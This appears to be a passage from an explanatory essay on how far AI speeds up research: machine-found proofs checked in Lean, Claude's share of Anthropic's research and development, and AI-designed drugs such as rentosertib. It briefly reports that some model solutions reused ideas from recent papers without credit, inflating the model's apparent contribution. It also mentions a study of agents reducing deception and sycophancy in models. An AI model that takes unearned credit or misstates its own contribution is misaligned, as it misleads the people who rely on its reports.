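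One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations of the form *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub> = *b*<sub>ij</sub> (mod *p*). The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The model's proof uses a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the code "some alien craziness".

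OpenAI also published a Lean proof, so experts could be confident in the result before they understood it. Moshkovitz found the paper practically impossible to read without AI help. She spent weeks working through it with Khot and other experts, using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, before explaining the new code in a three-hour public talk.

A mathematician had a larger part in work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Proving it would give mathematicians much better estimates of how many prime numbers there are below any given number. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but that it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

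On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in those parts, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checkers, including two that have been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

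People might have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft that he wrote without AI, and they are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The third result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points, and OpenAI's October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer. On 24 November, the company published a complete answer for the usual model of linear circuits. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough in that model, and no method can do better. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*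 reports that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with the research.

| Result | Who chose the problem | What AI contributed | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Khot posed it, and OpenAI gave it to the model | The whole proof, including a new code | A Lean proof, then weeks of study by experts |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge chose the approach | Key steps | Several independent checkers for Lean code |
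| Faster Fourier transform | OpenAI | The algorithms and the proof that no method is faster | A Lean proof of the November result |

None of this has much practical use yet. For a million data points, √(log *n*) is about 4.5 and log *n* is about 20, but the formulas leave out constant factors that could easily cancel the gain. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the October version, though he thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in the release would find uses for some of them.

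He also says the model solved about 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. People had solved none of them, so this rate is a poor argument for human superiority. But the rate depends on which problems OpenAI picked. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians has recommended that companies disclose how they choose problems.

### What Lean can't check

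Lean confirms that a piece of code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. When the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the code has no errors.

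Results without Lean proofs are riskier. OpenAI warned that some of them might have problems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts. That is a very low error rate, but it will probably rise as people read the rest.

Lean doesn't check for originality either. In August, an OpenAI model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computing, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that experts then found that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians build on earlier ideas too, so this is mainly a failure to give credit, but it made the model's contribution look larger than it was.

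The later results are harder to dismiss as recombining existing ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thinks OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, whereas Claude's full proof seems to use "completely different ingredients". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the full proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. Finding out could take months or years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Until then, nobody can say whether Claude developed new theory or used existing tools very skilfully.

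People have also found results in AI's work that its developers didn't point out. While reading a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one step would be a major result by itself. It implies that in any general circuit that checks a list for duplicates, the number of logic gates must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been stuck on such questions since the early 1970s, and OpenAI hadn't mentioned the result, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Specialists still have to confirm that step. People can also improve on AI's results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points, and mathematicians substantially strengthened the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

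Understanding doesn't have to lag so far behind. The startup Physical Superintelligence used Claude to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had co-authored. Experts had already gone through the proof and written a clear explanation by the time of the announcement, according to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. AI may also get better at explaining its own proofs. If mathematicians still work through them after that, it will be because they want to understand the answers.

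### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Good's argument depends on machines that design better machines, so AI companies' own research is a more direct test of it than number theory. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

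The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI judges badly overrated one model on the Remote Labor Index, and a similar bias could greatly inflate the 26%. That bias would not so easily explain the rise since February, unless it also grew over those six months.

Claude's share of the work is also not the same as its share of the progress. If people led as much research as before and Claude's projects were all additional, they would have added about 35% to the total amount of research (26/74). But if most of them were experiments that nobody had previously thought worth running, progress might hardly have sped up. And if Claude took over projects that people would otherwise have led, the total might not have changed at all.

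The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research progress. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean Anthropic's research is going 45 times as fast. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge says his 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis are "full of garbage" and that much of the material may prove unnecessary.

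These figures are good evidence that AI now does a substantial amount of AI research, but they can't show whether AI research has met the conditions for a self-sustaining feedback loop. Those conditions depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

### Finding answers and judging questions

In a study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

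The phrase "well-characterized" in the title is important because there was already a way to measure each failure, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. This suits AI, which can keep making attempts. Nobody has such a score for most of the important questions about AI safety, including whether a model would behave well in a situation its developers never thought of.

Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) tests judgement instead. AI models read 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and pick the better one in each pair. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

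The labels are experts' opinions rather than the results of the research, so a model's answer could differ from them and still be right. Judging by the estimate for people, experts also often disagree with one another. Even so, it is striking that models have improved so much at mathematics without visibly improving on this test, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would need both abilities.

Poor judgement matters more when experiments take more time and computing power. If each test takes ten minutes, an agent with a hundred ideas can try them all and keep the best. If each test takes a data centre a month, someone has to pick one or two, and a researcher who picks badly will waste most of the computing power. Weak judgement is therefore a larger obstacle to research on the biggest AI models than to work on small ones like those in Chen's study.

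### Rentosertib's path to a Phase 3 trial

Drug development depends on slow, expensive experiments. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and its chemists then made and tested fewer than 80 candidates. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), the process took about 18 months. Insilico says the conventional approach takes two and a half to four years.

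| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | 1.5 years |
| Animal tests and first safety trials in people | February 2021 to June 2023 | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2a trial, up to first results | June 2023 to November 2024 | 1.4 years |
| Preparing for Phase 3 | November 2024 to September 2026 | 1.8 years |
| Phase 3 trial and approval | From September 2026 | 3 to 4 years, if all goes well |

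AI clearly shortened only the first stage. By Insilico's figures, it saved one to two and a half years on a process that will still take ten or eleven years, or roughly 10 to 20% of the time the drug would otherwise have needed. Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would have had to wait until about 2028.

The later stages are slow partly because a drug's effects on the body take time to appear. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On the highest dose, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on average, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group (Xu and colleagues, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 2025). These two groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so the result is promising but could be partly luck. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether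 it was, and the law requires one before the company can sell the drug.

AI could save much more time by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine, even if every trial took as long as before. One drug that hasn't finished its trials isn't enough evidence to show whether AI raises the success rate.

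### More ideas than anyone can test

A survey of scientists suggests that other fields have a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. Nearly half used it every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

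Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, far more than the 3% of their time Danish workers saved with early chatbots. But people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and Google, which sells AI to scientists, was one of the organisations behind the survey.

Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose researchers at a laboratory propose ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so their backlog grows by two. With AI, they propose fifteen and test ten, so the backlog grows by five a month. They now test 25% more hypotheses than before but propose 50% more, and additional hypotheses won't help unless they are better or the researchers can test them faster.

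### Where people are still needed

The reasons why people are still involved differ from one stage of research to the next.

| Stage | What AI has done | What people still do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Little, in these cases | Choose nearly all of them | Choice, and perhaps ability |
| Generating ideas | Proofs, algorithms, a drug molecule, safety methods | Set the goal and sometimes the approach | Ability, in some fields |
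| Checking | Wrote proofs that Lean could check | Confirm that the statement is the right one; run trials | Ability and law |
| Building | Most of Anthropic's code | Make compounds, run laboratories, build chip factories | Ability, especially in robotics |
| Adoption | Very little | Approve, buy and use the results | Law and choice |

There is little evidence about how well AI chooses research problems. OpenAI told its model what to solve, Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis, and Chen's agents received a list of ten failures. Nobody let AI choose in these cases, so they don't show that it would have chosen badly. The TASTE results suggest that it might, but they cover only one field. Mathematicians may also want to keep the choice of problems for themselves. After the October release, the advisory group on AI and mathematics said that mathematicians "must be able to formulate their own questions".

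The "last invention" claim has gained the most support from AI's ability to generate ideas. In mathematics, AI now finds proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find for decades. It also seems to design drugs faster than people do, but it isn't yet clear that its drugs are better.

Checking is the part of research that varies most between fields. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to check the solution in Lean. Checking the drug rentosertib in clinical trials will have taken most of a decade. Computer simulations might replace some of those trials, but regulators would need good evidence that the simulations were reliable, and for now that evidence has to come from trials.

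Some delays at the last stage come from rules that people have chosen. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until a proof has appeared in a suitable publication, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance. That delay does little harm, since mathematicians can use the result in the meantime. Patients with lung disease can't simply start taking rentosertib while it awaits approval. Much better AI would not by itself change the rules on drug approval, which governments could change even if AI never improved.
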